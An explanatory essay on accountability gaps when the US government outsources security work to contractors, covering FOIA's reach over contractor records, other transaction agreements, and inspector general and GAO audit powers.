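# Accountability gaps when governments outsource national security work to contractors

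## What accountability means when the state hires out security work

Governments have long bought weapons from private companies. In recent decades they have also paid companies to guard convoys, question prisoners and analyse intelligence, which soldiers, spies and civil servants used to do, and lately to supply the AI models that armed forces use. A contractor here is a company, or one of its employees, that works for the government under an agreement and belongs to neither the civil service nor the armed forces. Critics worry that laws and officials have less control over this work when contractors do it than when public employees do. *Outsourcing Power*, by the Harvard law professor Martha Minow (2005), is one of the main statements of that concern.

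The United States' use of contractors in war has grown steeply. Dickinson's *Outsourcing Covert Activities* (2012) puts the ratio in the first Gulf War at one contractor for every hundred troops. Two decades later, about 260,000 contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan worked for the State Department, the US aid agency and the Department of Defense, and they often outnumbered the troops. Many of them delivered meals or cleaned latrines, but the dispute over accountability is mostly about those who carried guns, gathered intelligence or interrogated detainees.

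### A relation and a comparison

In politics, "accountability" often means little more than good government. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), narrowed it to a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A ministry that posts its files online is transparent, but Bovens does not count that as accountability because nobody in particular has to read the files or ask questions about them. Orders and budgets control what people do, but they are not accountability unless someone must later explain what was done. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can come from a third party. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot punish it, so they leave that to parliament, which presses the minister,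 who presses the agency.

Describing accountability in a particular case means identifying who answers to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences. Courts-martial punished soldiers who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison in Iraq. An Army report found that contract interpreters and interrogators were also directly or indirectly responsible for the abuse, but Dickinson wrote in 2012 that no contractor had faced any consequence.

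The accountability gap is the difference between how far a task can be scrutinised when a contractor does it and when public employees do it under the same secrecy. A scandal involving a contractor does not by itself prove a gap, because a public employee in the same job might have escaped scrutiny too. The gap can also narrow because officials and contractors both receive less scrutiny, as may happen when an inspector general's post is vacant. Inspectors general audit government departments from inside. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, in *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (2025), counted seventeen removals of Senate-confirmed inspectors general that year. Most of the posts emptied in January were still vacant more than eight months later.

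Most of the evidence is American, and some of it applies poorly to other countries. In Britain, Germany or the Netherlands, as Bovens describes, civil servants answer to a minister and the minister answers to parliament. An American department head answers to the president, and Congress can remove that person only by impeachment. Findings about audit clauses or understaffed contracting offices probably apply abroad better than findings about who resigns.

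### Three causes that look alike

When nobody properly checks a contractor's work, the cause may be outsourcing, secrecy or a shortage of people able to check it. Writers on the subject often treat these causes as one, though their remedies have little in common.

Outsourcing itself creates an accountability gap when a rule binds only government officials. Dan Guttman, a government contracting expert writing for the Center for Public Integrity in 2004, listed several such rules: conflict-of-interest law, pay caps, limits on political activity, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. Hiring more auditors doesn't close this kind of gap. That requires a new law, a contract clause with the same effect, or bringing the work back inside government.

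Secrecy hides the work of officials as well as contractors. Dickinson points out that information about covert operations is hard to get whether government employees or contractors carry them out. If secrecy affects both equally, it adds nothing to the gap as defined here, and the remedy is to declassify more or give more overseers security clearances. But scrutiny of companies relies on competitors, journalists and private lawsuits, all of which need open information, so classification may weaken accountability more when a contractor does the work. Companies can also resist questions by claiming that the answers are commercially confidential.

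The shortage of overseers is the easiest cause to document. Guttman reports that between the 1990 and 1999 fiscal years the Department of Defense cut the workforce that buys goods and services and manages contracts from 460,516 people to 230,556, while the number of purchasing actions rose by about 12 percent. In 2003 the department's inspector general examined 113 service contract actions and found problems such as weak competition or missing surveillance in at least 98. The Army obtained interrogators for Abu Ghraib from the company CACI through an information technology services arrangement that the Department of the Interior administered for a fee. Apparently nobody at either department checked whether the arrangement covered interrogation, although neither secrecy rules nor gaps in the statutes prevented them from doing so.

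The causes also reinforce each other. Minow notes that Congress capped the number of civil servants but not contract staff, which pushed work out of government while downsizing left fewer people who could supervise it. The Department of Defense then hired companies to supervise other companies. In Iraq, a British-run firm, Aegis, won a $293 million contract that included coordinating more than fifty private security companies.

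One way to separate the causes of an accountability failure is to imagine changing them one at a time. If the failure would remain with a civil servant doing the contractor's job, the more likely cause is secrecy or generally weak oversight. If it would disappear once the agency had enough trained contract managers, the more likely cause is a staffing shortage. Failures that fit neither case can be attributed to outsourcing itself.

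### Who checks, and under what kind of agreement

The department or other executive agency that needs the work signs the contract and has the first duty to supervise it. Most large agencies have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency's programmes and reports to its head and to Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 70 inspectors general whose posts were created by statute. They hire their own staff and have access to agency records.

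The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits on behalf of Congress. Its reports are influential, but they only make recommendations. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) found that the government had fully carried out two of 19 earlier recommendations on cost reporting in the nuclear weapons programme that were still outstanding in 2023. Congressional committees can go further by holding hearings, writing laws and shaping budgets in response to an auditor's findings.

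How much these bodies can see depends partly on the legal form of the agreement. The usual form is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rulebook for US government purchases. The FAR supplies set clauses on audit, disputes and records, so officials do not have to draft these protections themselves.

An other transaction agreement is also binding, but it falls largely outside the FAR, and the two sides negotiate most of its terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) lists the rules that don't apply, including the cost accounting standards, the Contract Disputes Act and the Truth in Negotiations Act, which makes companies disclose cost data. Parts of FOIA and the budget laws still apply. Officials may write an audit clause into the agreement, and generally must give GAO limited access to records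 when payments exceed $5 million. Much of the scrutiny that the FAR would have guaranteed therefore depends on what one official negotiates.

Supporters value other transaction agreements because they attract companies that find ordinary government contracting too slow or too intrusive. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Department of Defense committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for the department's software acquisition programmes, and in April the president ordered the department to prefer them more widely. GAO warns that these agreements could reduce accountability and transparency. Some defence officials seem to share the concern. For ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined, the plan was to move to standard contracts for production, which officials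 said gave them a better view of company costs.

The agreement may also run through a consortium manager, usually a non-profit that recruits companies working in a given technology and handles the paperwork. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) describes the usual steps. The department and the manager first sign a base agreement that sets the general terms. The department then picks a member company for a particular project and awards the project to the manager, which issues a sub-award to the company. About half of the money for prototypes under other transaction agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went through consortium managers.

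Paying through a middleman makes it harder to tell from public records who received the money. In federal spending data one manager, Advanced Technology International, appears to have received $15.5 billion over those four years, although it passed most of the money on to others. Since 2022 the department has required its offices to report which member companies do the work. GAO (2022) also recommended that the department tell Congress and the public how much each consortium receives, and GAO lists that recommendation as only partly addressed.

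At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the state owns the buildings and equipment while a company or university runs them. Eight laboratories and factories in the US nuclear weapons complex work this way. The government can hardly claim not to know where the work happens or who does it, yet GAO reports that Congress and the responsible agency have struggled to establish the total cost of programmes because each operator keeps its accounts differently. Minow cites decades of trouble at Los Alamos, which the University of California ran, including lost classified material and guards who failed skills tests. She blames the Department of Energy most, for never holding its contractors accountable.

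These forms overlap. A consortium agreement is an other transaction agreement with an intermediary, and the operators of the nuclear sites work under a special kind of FAR contract.

### The argument in three premises

The general case against outsourcing security work, as far as accountability goes, comes down to this:

1. Public employees' work is exposed to certain channels of scrutiny: records requests, audits, courts, discipline and political responsibility.
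2. The same work is less exposed to them when a contractor does it.
3. Nothing else makes up the difference.

If all three hold, hiring out the work makes it less accountable. Minow's argument relies most on the third. She argues that military contractors are in theory disciplined by both public oversight and the market, but often escape both. Agencies award work without competition. Because the government is the only buyer and a few firms dominate supply, it has difficulty suspending a large contractor or even making it document its costs. She also raises a democratic objection, which she credits to the political scientist Deborah Avant and the legal scholar Jon Michaels, that contractors let a president act abroad with less interference from Congress. In 1994, for example, the United States licensed a private company to advise Croatia's government, which gave Croatia the benefit of American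 military help without an official American mission. Guttman and the procurement lawyer Steven Schooner reach similar conclusions from the perspective of government contracting.

Minow's evidence is stronger on poor supervision than on contractor performance. Much of it consists of audits from the Balkans and the early Iraq war that show the Department of Defense failing to supervise contractors, which is a staffing and management problem. A defender of contracting could accept all of these audits and ask for more contract managers. Minow partly concedes this, since she argues that monitoring is inadequate wherever one draws the line around work that only officials should do. She also admits that poor disclosure kept her from knowing how well contractors perform, and she counts this against outsourcing. That is a fair complaint about openness, but it doesn't show that the undisclosed work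 was bad.

Dickinson agrees that tools designed for employees translate poorly to contractors, but she complicates the second premise. In her view, the law already allowed more prosecutions than the government brought, and the main problem was enforcement. In 2006, a federal court convicted a contractor, David Passaro, of abusing an Afghan detainee during an interrogation. She would build a dedicated investigation unit before writing many new statutes. She also thinks well-drafted contracts could supply some of the missing discipline through training requirements, outside accreditation or a right for injured people to sue, which bears directly on the third premise. The first premise is weakest where national security work is most secret, because the public sees little of what officials do there either.

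### One analyst, two employers

A hypothetical case shows how uneven the accountability gap can be. A civil servant in a defence intelligence agency spends a year writing classified assessments of a foreign missile programme. She then resigns and joins a consulting firm, which sends her back to the same desk to do the same work. Such moves do happen. A West Point law professor told Minow that officers can retire and return the next day as consultants in essentially the same role, drawing both a pension and a new salary.

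Outsiders see equally little of an intelligence analyst's assessments whether she works for an agency or a contractor, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts classified information. But they may have access to less of the paperwork about her work when a contractor employs her. At an agency, her training file and a supervisor's email doubting her sources are agency records, meaning documents that the agency created or obtained and controls when a FOIA request arrives. At a contractor, some of that material may be only on the firm's computers, where FOIA does not normally apply.

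When an employee moves from an agency to a contractor, the inspector general can still read the agency's files on her, but needs an audit clause, a subpoena or the firm's cooperation to see the firm's own files. Her boss is now a company manager, and the agency must correct her through the contract. In December 2000 the Army classed intelligence work as an inherently governmental function, meaning work so closely tied to public authority that US rules reserve it for government employees. It did so partly because managing a contract gives much weaker control than commanding staff. The Army's field manual on battlefield contractors, which a contractor wrote, left out this ruling.

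Prosecutors can charge an analyst who sells an assessment to a foreign power whether she is a civil servant or a contractor. If she instead exaggerates a missile threat while owning shares in a company that makes interceptors, she may be committing a federal crime as a civil servant. That conflict-of-interest law does not cover her as a contractor, so much depends on her firm's own rules and what the agency wrote into the contract. In private lawsuits, however, the contracting firm may be more exposed than an official, at least on paper. Federal law generally makes the United States the defendant in the official's place, with the government's own immunities, whereas the firm has to persuade a court that it merely followed government specifications.

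*Who takes the political blame?* In the first year, she answers through her supervisors to the agency head, who answers to the president and, in closed session, to the congressional intelligence committees. In the second year, the agency head still answers for hiring the firm but can now blame it. Bovens calls this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell whom to question. After Abu Ghraib, CACI denied that its employees had taken part in the abuse and said the individuals in question no longer worked for it. Titan, which supplied interpreters, said the man linked to its operations worked for a subcontractor. A committee that accepted both answers would still not know which official should have been supervising these workers.

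## Which contractor records freedom-of-information law reaches

When the analyst in the example above moved to a consulting firm, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) stopped covering some of the paperwork about her. Anyone, including foreigners, may file a FOIA request without giving a reason, but the request must go to a federal agency and seek an agency record. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law's definition of an agency includes executive and military departments, government-controlled corporations and independent regulators. It excludes Congress and the courts, and judges have also excluded the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The definition does not cover companies that merely work for the government.

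Courts could in theory treat a company as an agency if officials controlled its detailed, day-to-day work, but setting or enforcing standards isn't enough. Harry Hammitt's survey in *Privatization* describes a 1998 case about Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory run by a contractor. The court declined to treat Sandia as an agency because the Department of Energy oversaw it heavily but did not manage it from day to day. Under this test, an agency that supervises a contractor loosely, perhaps because it has too few contract managers, also makes the contractor's files harder for the public to get.

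### What makes a document an agency record

Requesters cannot ask the companies for documents, so they ask agencies for the companies' documents instead. Congress never defined "agency record", but the U.S. Supreme Court supplied part of a definition in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A group of private doctors had run a long study of diabetes treatments on about $15 million of federal grants. They reported that a common drug raised the risk of death from heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration proposed new warning labels. A committee of diabetes specialists wanted to check the raw data, some 55 million records, but the doctors refused to share them. The committee then asked the government for the data. The government had the right to inspect the data and take permanent custody of them, but had never used it.

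The Court ruled that the data were not agency records, because FOIA applies to records an agency has obtained, not those it could have obtained. The government's use of the study's findings did not change this. The justices thought Congress had deliberately left private grantees out of the law to preserve their autonomy, and that a broad reading of "agency record" would indirectly undo that choice.

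The Supreme Court supplied the other half of the definition of agency records in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). A publisher of tax news had asked the Justice Department for the court decisions it received in tax cases. The Court held that these were agency records, even though courts are not agencies and the department had not written the decisions. For a document to qualify, an agency must have created or obtained it and must control it when the request arrives. Control means that the document came into the agency's possession in the legitimate conduct of its duties.

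Whether a document is an agency record doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. A company's report becomes an agency record once an official receives it in the course of work, and in court the agency must prove that a document is not an agency record. But an agency's right to demand a company's file doesn't make that file an agency record until the agency uses the right, and a requester can't make it do so.

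*Forsham* was about a grant, and Congress later loosened the rule for grants but not for contracts. A 1998 amendment named after Senator Richard Shelby extended freedom-of-information law to research data that universities, hospitals and other non-profit bodies produce under federal grants. Hammitt notes that the White House budget office interprets the amendment narrowly, as covering only studies that an agency used as the basis for a regulation.

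Some judges have found control without possession. In *Burka* (1996) the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, treated a contractor's data tapes from a survey on teenage smoking as agency records, because the health department had closely supervised how the contractor collected and analysed the data. The Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor* lists the four factors this court weighs:

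- whether the document's creator meant to keep control or give it up;
- whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it likes;
- how far officials have read it or relied on it;
- how far it has become part of the agency's own files.

Any requester may bring a FOIA suit in Washington, so people who live elsewhere can use this approach too, but it has helped few of them. In *Freedom of Information Act (In)Applicability to Government Contractors*, Sekera and Agostino (2017) reviewed the cases in the Justice Department's FOIA manual and found that courts mostly refused access to contractors' records. One exception was an Army ammunition plant's telephone directory, which a contractor had compiled at public expense and marked as government property.

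In 2007 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act's definition of a record to include information that a government contractor keeps for an agency "for the purposes of records management". The Department of Justice applies this only to storage, because it reads the amendment as covering only information that would already be an agency record. On this reading, an agency that sends its own files to a storage firm must still be able to search them for requesters, but the act does not cover files that a contractor produces while doing its own job. The wording could also be read more broadly, to cover any file that an agency tells a contractor to keep.

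The history of the amendment mostly supports the department. The Senate committee's report referred to contractors that keep records for the government. The department had also told Congress that it would have "very serious concerns" about any wording meant to overturn *Forsham* and *Tax Analysts*.

### Files the Forest Service never saw

All of these arguments came up in the Tenth Circuit's *Rocky Mountain Wild, Inc. v. United States Forest Service* (2018). A developer wanted to swap private land for federal land in the Rio Grande National Forest. Under a memorandum with the Forest Service, the developer hired a consultancy, Western Ecological Resource, to write the environmental impact statement, which the Forest Service published. An environmental group requested the files and reached agreement on everything except the documents the consultancy and its 13 subcontractors had never shared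 with the Forest Service.

The facts strongly favored the requester. The consultancy's agreement described its work product as belonging to the Forest Service and required the consultancy to index its files as the agency directed. If anyone challenged the project in court, the consultancy had to hand over whatever the agency asked for.

The court still found that none of the documents were agency records. The Forest Service had supervised through meetings, briefings and a task list, which fell well short of day-to-day control. Owning the documents gave the agency little more than the ability to obtain them, which *Forsham* had held was not enough. The 2007 amendment did not apply because the developer had hired the consultancy to write an impact statement, not to manage records. The judges distinguished *Burka* because the health department in that case had planned to take the tapes soon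 and had not seemed to contest that it controlled them. They left open whether *Burka* fits Supreme Court precedent.

The decision binds federal courts in New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. In 1998 a trial judge there ruled that some Department of Energy contractor records were agency records, partly because the contract showed that the department meant to keep control of them. That reasoning now looks doubtful there, at least where it rests on the contract alone.

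The trial judge in the Forest Service case worried about a "blind spot" in which an agency could hand a task to a contractor, review the work on site without taking copies, and then have the contractor send over a chosen part of it. The Tenth Circuit replied that this had not happened, and that if it did, courts would deal with it under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. A court reviewing a decision under that Act looks at everything the agency considered, directly or indirectly. The environmental group had won a separate case about gaps in the agency's record of what it had considered.

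Review under the Administrative Procedure Act works reasonably well for a land swap but poorly for most national security work. It requires a final decision that somebody can challenge in court, and guarding a convoy or questioning a prisoner rarely produces one. The Act also excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

### What an agency may withhold

Once an agency holds a contractor's document, it may withhold some or all of the contents under FOIA's nine exemptions. It cannot use those exemptions to withhold information from Congress, although the executive branch interprets "Congress" to mean the two chambers and their committees, not individual members.

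Classification keeps a document from being released whether a soldier or a company employee wrote it. But classification rules cover more company records than FOIA does. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify information produced "by or for" the government, so a file held only by a contractor can be classified without being an agency record.

An agency may even refuse to confirm that records exist, which can conceal the contractor's identity as well as its work. This is called a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA's cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes was mining the sea floor.

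Outsourcing itself narrows what the public can see under FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. The exemption covers commercial or financial information obtained from a "person", a word that in FOIA includes companies but not federal agencies, so an agency's own reports don't normally qualify. For decades, courts also usually protected information that a company had to give the government only if the company showed that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to collect.

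The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much food-stamp money individual shops took in, and a grocers' trade association opposed disclosure. The Court gave "confidential" its everyday meaning and held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The majority did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. Three justices would still have required genuine harm.

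A contractor can meet much of this test by marking documents and limiting who sees them, and an official can supply the rest by promising confidentiality in the agreement. If an agency decides to release a document anyway, the company can sue to stop it. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, however, an agency that wants to withhold a document must reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that, for business information, this means the company's commercial or financial interests. Harm to the company is therefore partly back in the analysis, but the public's need for the information is not considered.

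FOIA also exempts privileged memos within and between agencies, such as a lawyer's advice or candid recommendations before a decision. Most federal appeals courts treat an outside consultant's advice as internal if the consultant was serving the agency much as an employee would. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, adopted this rule in 2021 in a case about a firm that had advised the Federal Aviation Administration on screening air traffic controllers. The Supreme Court had set a limit in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), refusing to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal because the tribes were pressing their own claims to scarce water.

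Pinnacle, a company that had managed Army housing, asked for the Army's correspondence with another former housing manager, with which it was in a dispute. The Fourth Circuit let the Army withhold the correspondence, reasoning that the Army and the other company had a common interest in a lawsuit. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected in *Reporters Committee asks U.S. Supreme Court to ensure government contractors can't hide* that any firm seeking a government benefit could then claim to be something like an agency employee.

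Even without the Fourth Circuit's ruling, the rules on consultants favor agencies over requesters. Courts treat a consultant as part of the agency when the agency wants to withhold the consultant's advice, but as an outsider under *Forsham* when a requester wants the working papers behind it. The same papers on an employee's computer would be agency records, though the employee's advice might be privileged too.

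### The five-year shield

Companies that seek other transaction agreements get further protection. Section 4021(i) of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* protects certain information from forced disclosure under FOIA for five years after the Department of Defense receives it. The section covers proposals, including their abstracts and supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. The company must have submitted the material in a process that could have led to an award to that company, so losing bidders get the same protection as winners. A proposal qualifies even if nobody treated it as confidential.

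The shield's wording does not cover the signed agreement. Companies submit proposals, business plans and technical information to win an award, but the agreement is the award itself, and the department helps write it. However, officials may attach the proposal or copy its description of the work into the agreement, and the department could then claim the shield for those pages.

The law on ordinary defence contracts exempts competitive proposals from disclosure under FOIA, unless the contract sets out the proposal or incorporates it by reference. Section 4021(i) also protects proposals but contains no such exception. It probably covers proposals for prototypes as well as for research, because the department makes prototype agreements under the authority of the same section.

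The department's conduct fits the narrower reading. It released heavily redacted agreements with four AI companies within about a year of signing them, after a lawsuit described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). This is weaker evidence than a court ruling because the shield only prevents requesters from compelling disclosure, and the department may disclose voluntarily.

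### Agreements missing from the spending databases

A FOIA request has to describe the records well enough for an official to find them, which is hard if the requester doesn't know that an agreement exists. Requesters usually look for ordinary contracts on USAspending.gov, a public website that Congress ordered in 2006, but other transaction agreements have not appeared there. According to Senator Joni Ernst's office, in *Senate Unanimously Passes Ernst-led Bipartisan Bill to Stop Secret Spending*, the Pentagon awarded $25.5 billion through these agreements over two years and committed to spending another $44 billion.

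Ernst's office accuses bureaucrats of circumventing the law by withholding the data. But Eric Burlison, the Missouri representative who managed the bill in the House, said during debate that existing law did not require agencies to report these agreements on the site (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress had to add the agreements to the definition of a federal award, which supports his account.

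Congress had already tried to make this spending more visible. A 2018 law required the Department of Defense to collect data on its other transactions, but the data was for officials to use. In December 2021, another law required the Secretary of Defense to set up procedures within a year for putting individual agreements in a public, searchable database, with an exception for national security. Four and a half years later, members of the House were still describing the spending as hidden.

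Some information was public in the Federal Procurement Data System, a less user-friendly database. Jack Poulson's *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* (2025) reported that the government had stopped showing details of other transaction agreements there to anyone without a registered account. Helpline staff told Poulson that the change was deliberate. The government restored anonymous access on 28 January 2025, but in late February 2026 the site began redirecting visitors to a newer one that requires a login. A back-end data feed kept working.

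Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million agreement to train staff at the military's cyberwarfare command, and that hardly anyone outside a procurement analysis firm had remarked on it. Poulson partly blames this lack of attention on the reporting rules for other transaction agreements. By then, the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's better-known frontier AI agreement, which news reports routinely valued at its $200 million ceiling.

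The Stop Secret Spending Act should fix much of this. The president signed it on 11 September 2026 (FingerLakes1.com, *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials*, 2026). The Treasury has three years to get data on other transactions flowing automatically to USAspending.gov. If that isn't happening after one year, it must publish a list of the previous fiscal year's agreements with detailed descriptions. Every year it must also report how much spending is missing from the site and why, and classification is one reason it can give.

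Another listed reason is that the money went to "a subaward below a primary subaward". A company that works through a consortium already gets its money as a subaward, so its own subcontractors may not be disclosed. The Act covers only payments and gives nobody a right to a contractor's files.

### Three documents from one checkpoint

Suppose a company has an other transaction agreement to supply prototype software that flags suspicious vehicles at a military checkpoint. The software flags the wrong car, and soldiers fire on it. A reporter asks the Department of Defense for the agreement, the report that the company emailed to the programme office afterwards, and the software's log from that day, which is on the company's server.

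The signed agreement is an agency record because the department helped write it and keeps a copy. The reporter can expect redactions of classified details and of prices or technical methods that the company treats as private, and perhaps a dispute about pages taken from the proposal. Here outsourcing creates a document that the public can request. If the Army had built the software itself, there would be orders and budget lines but no agreement with a price and a list of tasks.

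The incident report became an agency record when the programme office received it. The government might withhold classified parts, as it would with an Army report. The company might also argue that it keeps such reports private and that the department promised to do the same, an argument the Army could not make about its own report. The five-year protection from disclosure should not apply, because the company sent the report to account for an accident, not to win an award. That would be less clear if the company had submitted the report as technical information to support a production deal the two sides were already negotiating.

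The company could also have avoided the problem by describing the accident by phone or showing officials the report on its own screen. Notes that officials took for their work would usually be agency records, but the report itself might not be, which is close to the trial judge's blind spot.

Freedom-of-information law almost certainly doesn't cover the log, even if the agreement lets the department demand it, because the company created it and the department has never obtained it. If officials collect it next month, the reporter can file a new request. If soldiers had run the same software on an Army server, the log would have been an agency record from the start, though the same secrecy rules would have applied. Outsourcing itself creates this gap, and more contract managers would narrow it only if they routinely collected logs.

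The reporter could also argue that any entries soldiers typed into the company's system are agency records. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the D.C. Circuit held that a White House science official's work emails remained agency records even though a private organisation maintained the account. A court might not accept the comparison, because an official's inbox is quite different from a contractor's server log.

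### Different rules elsewhere

Several US states apply their open-records laws to private bodies that do public work. Hammitt surveyed these laws in the 2000s, so details may have changed. In Georgia, a court ordered access to the personnel records of school bus drivers even though a private company employed them and held the files. Ohio's supreme court did the same for job applications that a city's recruitment consultant had received. New York's highest court ruled that a list of course books was a public record because a contractor kept it for a state college, whether or not the college had custody. However, the court found the list exempt from disclosure as confidential business information.

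Other states base coverage on public funding. Kentucky's law covered bodies that got at least 25 percent of the money they spent in the state from state or local government. A rule like that would cover a firm that depends on defence work but miss a large technology company with a small defence business. In 2012 Kentucky stopped counting money earned under competitively awarded contracts, which would exempt many contractors.

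Connecticut has the most relevant history. Its courts asked whether a private body was "the functional equivalent of a public agency", and in 2000 they held that a company testing car emissions for the state was not, because it was only providing a service. The legislature responded the next year with a law covering contracts worth more than $2.5 million for performing a government function. These contracts must give the agency a right to copies of the related records and state that the agency may disclose them under the state's information law. A similar law covering the checkpoint would let the reporter ask the department for the log without waiting for officials to decide they wanted it.

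Companies have reasons to resist such rules. Searching files costs money, rivals also make requests, and some firms might stop bidding for government work. Another concern, from *Forsham*, is the independence of private researchers, but it is much weaker for a company that guards convoys on the government's orders than for doctors running a clinical study.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 uses a different test. Information counts as held by a public authority if someone else holds it on the authority's behalf, so the Act can cover a contractor's files that never reached a ministry. The question is then whether the company held the checkpoint log for the Ministry of Defence or for its own purposes, and the answer usually depends heavily on the contract. Ministers can also bring a company directly under the Act if it provides a service that is a public authority's own function, though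 they have rarely used this power. In 2016, Scotland extended its own separate Act to companies that run private prisons.

British law is stricter than American law on secrecy. The Act does not cover the security and intelligence agencies, whereas the CIA is subject to FOIA. An absolute exemption also covers information that those British agencies supply to other public bodies. Someone in Britain who requested the missile analyst's training file would probably have no more success than an American, whoever employed her.

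## How far inspectors general and auditors can follow a contractor

The reporter in the checkpoint example cannot get the company's log, but an inspector general probably can, because official investigators have powers that FOIA requesters lack. Congress clearly means them to use those powers on companies. The U.S. Code section *Disclosure of Government Contractor Audit Findings* requires inspectors general to send Congress a list of completed contract audits with significant findings, such as more than $10 million in questioned costs. Leaders of the relevant committees can then demand a full copy of an audit, which the department must hand over within 14 days.

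The law mostly lets inspectors general reach contractors, at least for documents, although critics often claim that contractors escape them. The critics' claim is closer to the truth about what overseers have managed in practice.

### Documents, people and buildings

An inspector general may see any record that is available to the department and relates to its programmes. According to the U.S. Code, only a law that expressly names inspectors general can limit that access. "Available to" may cover more than FOIA's concept of an agency record, since a contractor's file is arguably available to a department whose contract entitles it to collect that file.

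An inspector general can subpoena documents directly from a company, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. It covers paper, electronic data and physical objects, even if the department never held them, so the *Forsham* rule that defeats FOIA requesters does not stop investigators. The Pentagon inspector general's *DoD Inspector General Subpoena Reference Guide* (2023), written for the office's field agents, says a subpoena is often the only way to compel key records.

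Inspectors general can subpoena companies but not federal agencies, so their formal power to obtain records is stronger against a contractor than against a department. If officials withhold a file, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the department, who may have ordered it.

Testimony, by contrast, is easier to get from civil servants than from contractors. Most inspectors general can take a sworn statement from anyone willing to give one, but they cannot force a private person to talk. They cannot subpoena testimony from civil servants either, but they rarely need to, because a department can order its staff to answer questions and discipline those who refuse. (Employees who fear prosecution can generally stay silent unless they are promised that prosecutors won't use their answers.) The missile analyst who moved to a consulting firm could decline to discuss her second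 year at the desk, when she was a contractor. She could also decline to discuss her first, when she was a government employee, because the agency could no longer order her to answer after she resigned. Part of this gap therefore comes from people leaving government, whoever employs them next.

A standard ethics clause in larger contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires the company to give investigators timely access to employees who have relevant information. This requirement does not apply to small businesses or sellers of commercial products, and individual employees may still refuse to speak.

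Unlike most inspectors general, the Pentagon's can subpoena witnesses, though not federal employees. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* requires the office to give the Attorney General seven days' notice first. Yet the DoD OIG's *Subpoena Program Frequently Asked Questions* includes guidance to investigators that the office's subpoenas cannot compel testimony. This guidance probably concerns only the everyday subpoena for documents, but it suggests that field agents do not think of compelled testimony as a routine tool.

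A department has to give its inspector general office space on its own premises, but no inspector general has a general right to enter a company's building. Investigators with law enforcement powers can get a search warrant if they show probable cause. The U.S. Code's *Inspection authority* (2006) also let GAO and the contracting agency's inspector general inspect contractors' and subcontractors' facilities and books to check for kickbacks.

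| What the inspector general wants | From a company | From the inspector general's own department |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and data | Subpoena | Direct access, no subpoena |
| Testimony | Voluntary in most cases; the Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena witnesses | Department can order its staff to answer |
| Entry to premises | Consent, a contract right, a kickback inspection or a search warrant | Offices inside the department |
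| Remedy for a refusal to hand over records | Court order | Report to the department's head |

The Secretary of Defense may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an audit, or from issuing a subpoena, if the work requires information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure could seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to send Congress the reasons. This power covers the military's own files as well as contractors' files, so any loss of scrutiny here results from secrecy rather than outsourcing.

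### GAO needs a right of access first

GAO has firmer legal tools against departments than inspectors general do. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the Comptroller General can write to the head of an agency that withholds a record, report the refusal to the president and Congress after 20 days, and sue after another 20. GAO has less power over companies. It can subpoena a private party's record only if a law or an agreement by that party already gives it access, so its reach depends heavily on the clauses that officials put in the contract.

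Most ordinary defence contracts must give the Government Accountability Office (GAO) access to the contractor's records. The U.S. Code's *Examination of records of contractor* requires every contract awarded without sealed bids, except small purchases, to let GAO examine records that directly pertain to the contract and involve transactions relating to it. The right covers subcontractors and lasts until three years after the final payment. GAO may also interview current employees about those transactions, a power the general statute does not give most inspectors general, but it can subpoena only records. A company need not create any record that it would not otherwise keep.

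The words "directly pertain" can limit which contractor records auditors may see. In 1983 the Supreme Court read similar language narrowly in a dispute between GAO and the drug maker Merck. It denied GAO access to records of most of the company's research and marketing costs, because Merck had sold its drugs to the government at fixed prices and those costs were not directly tied to the contracts.

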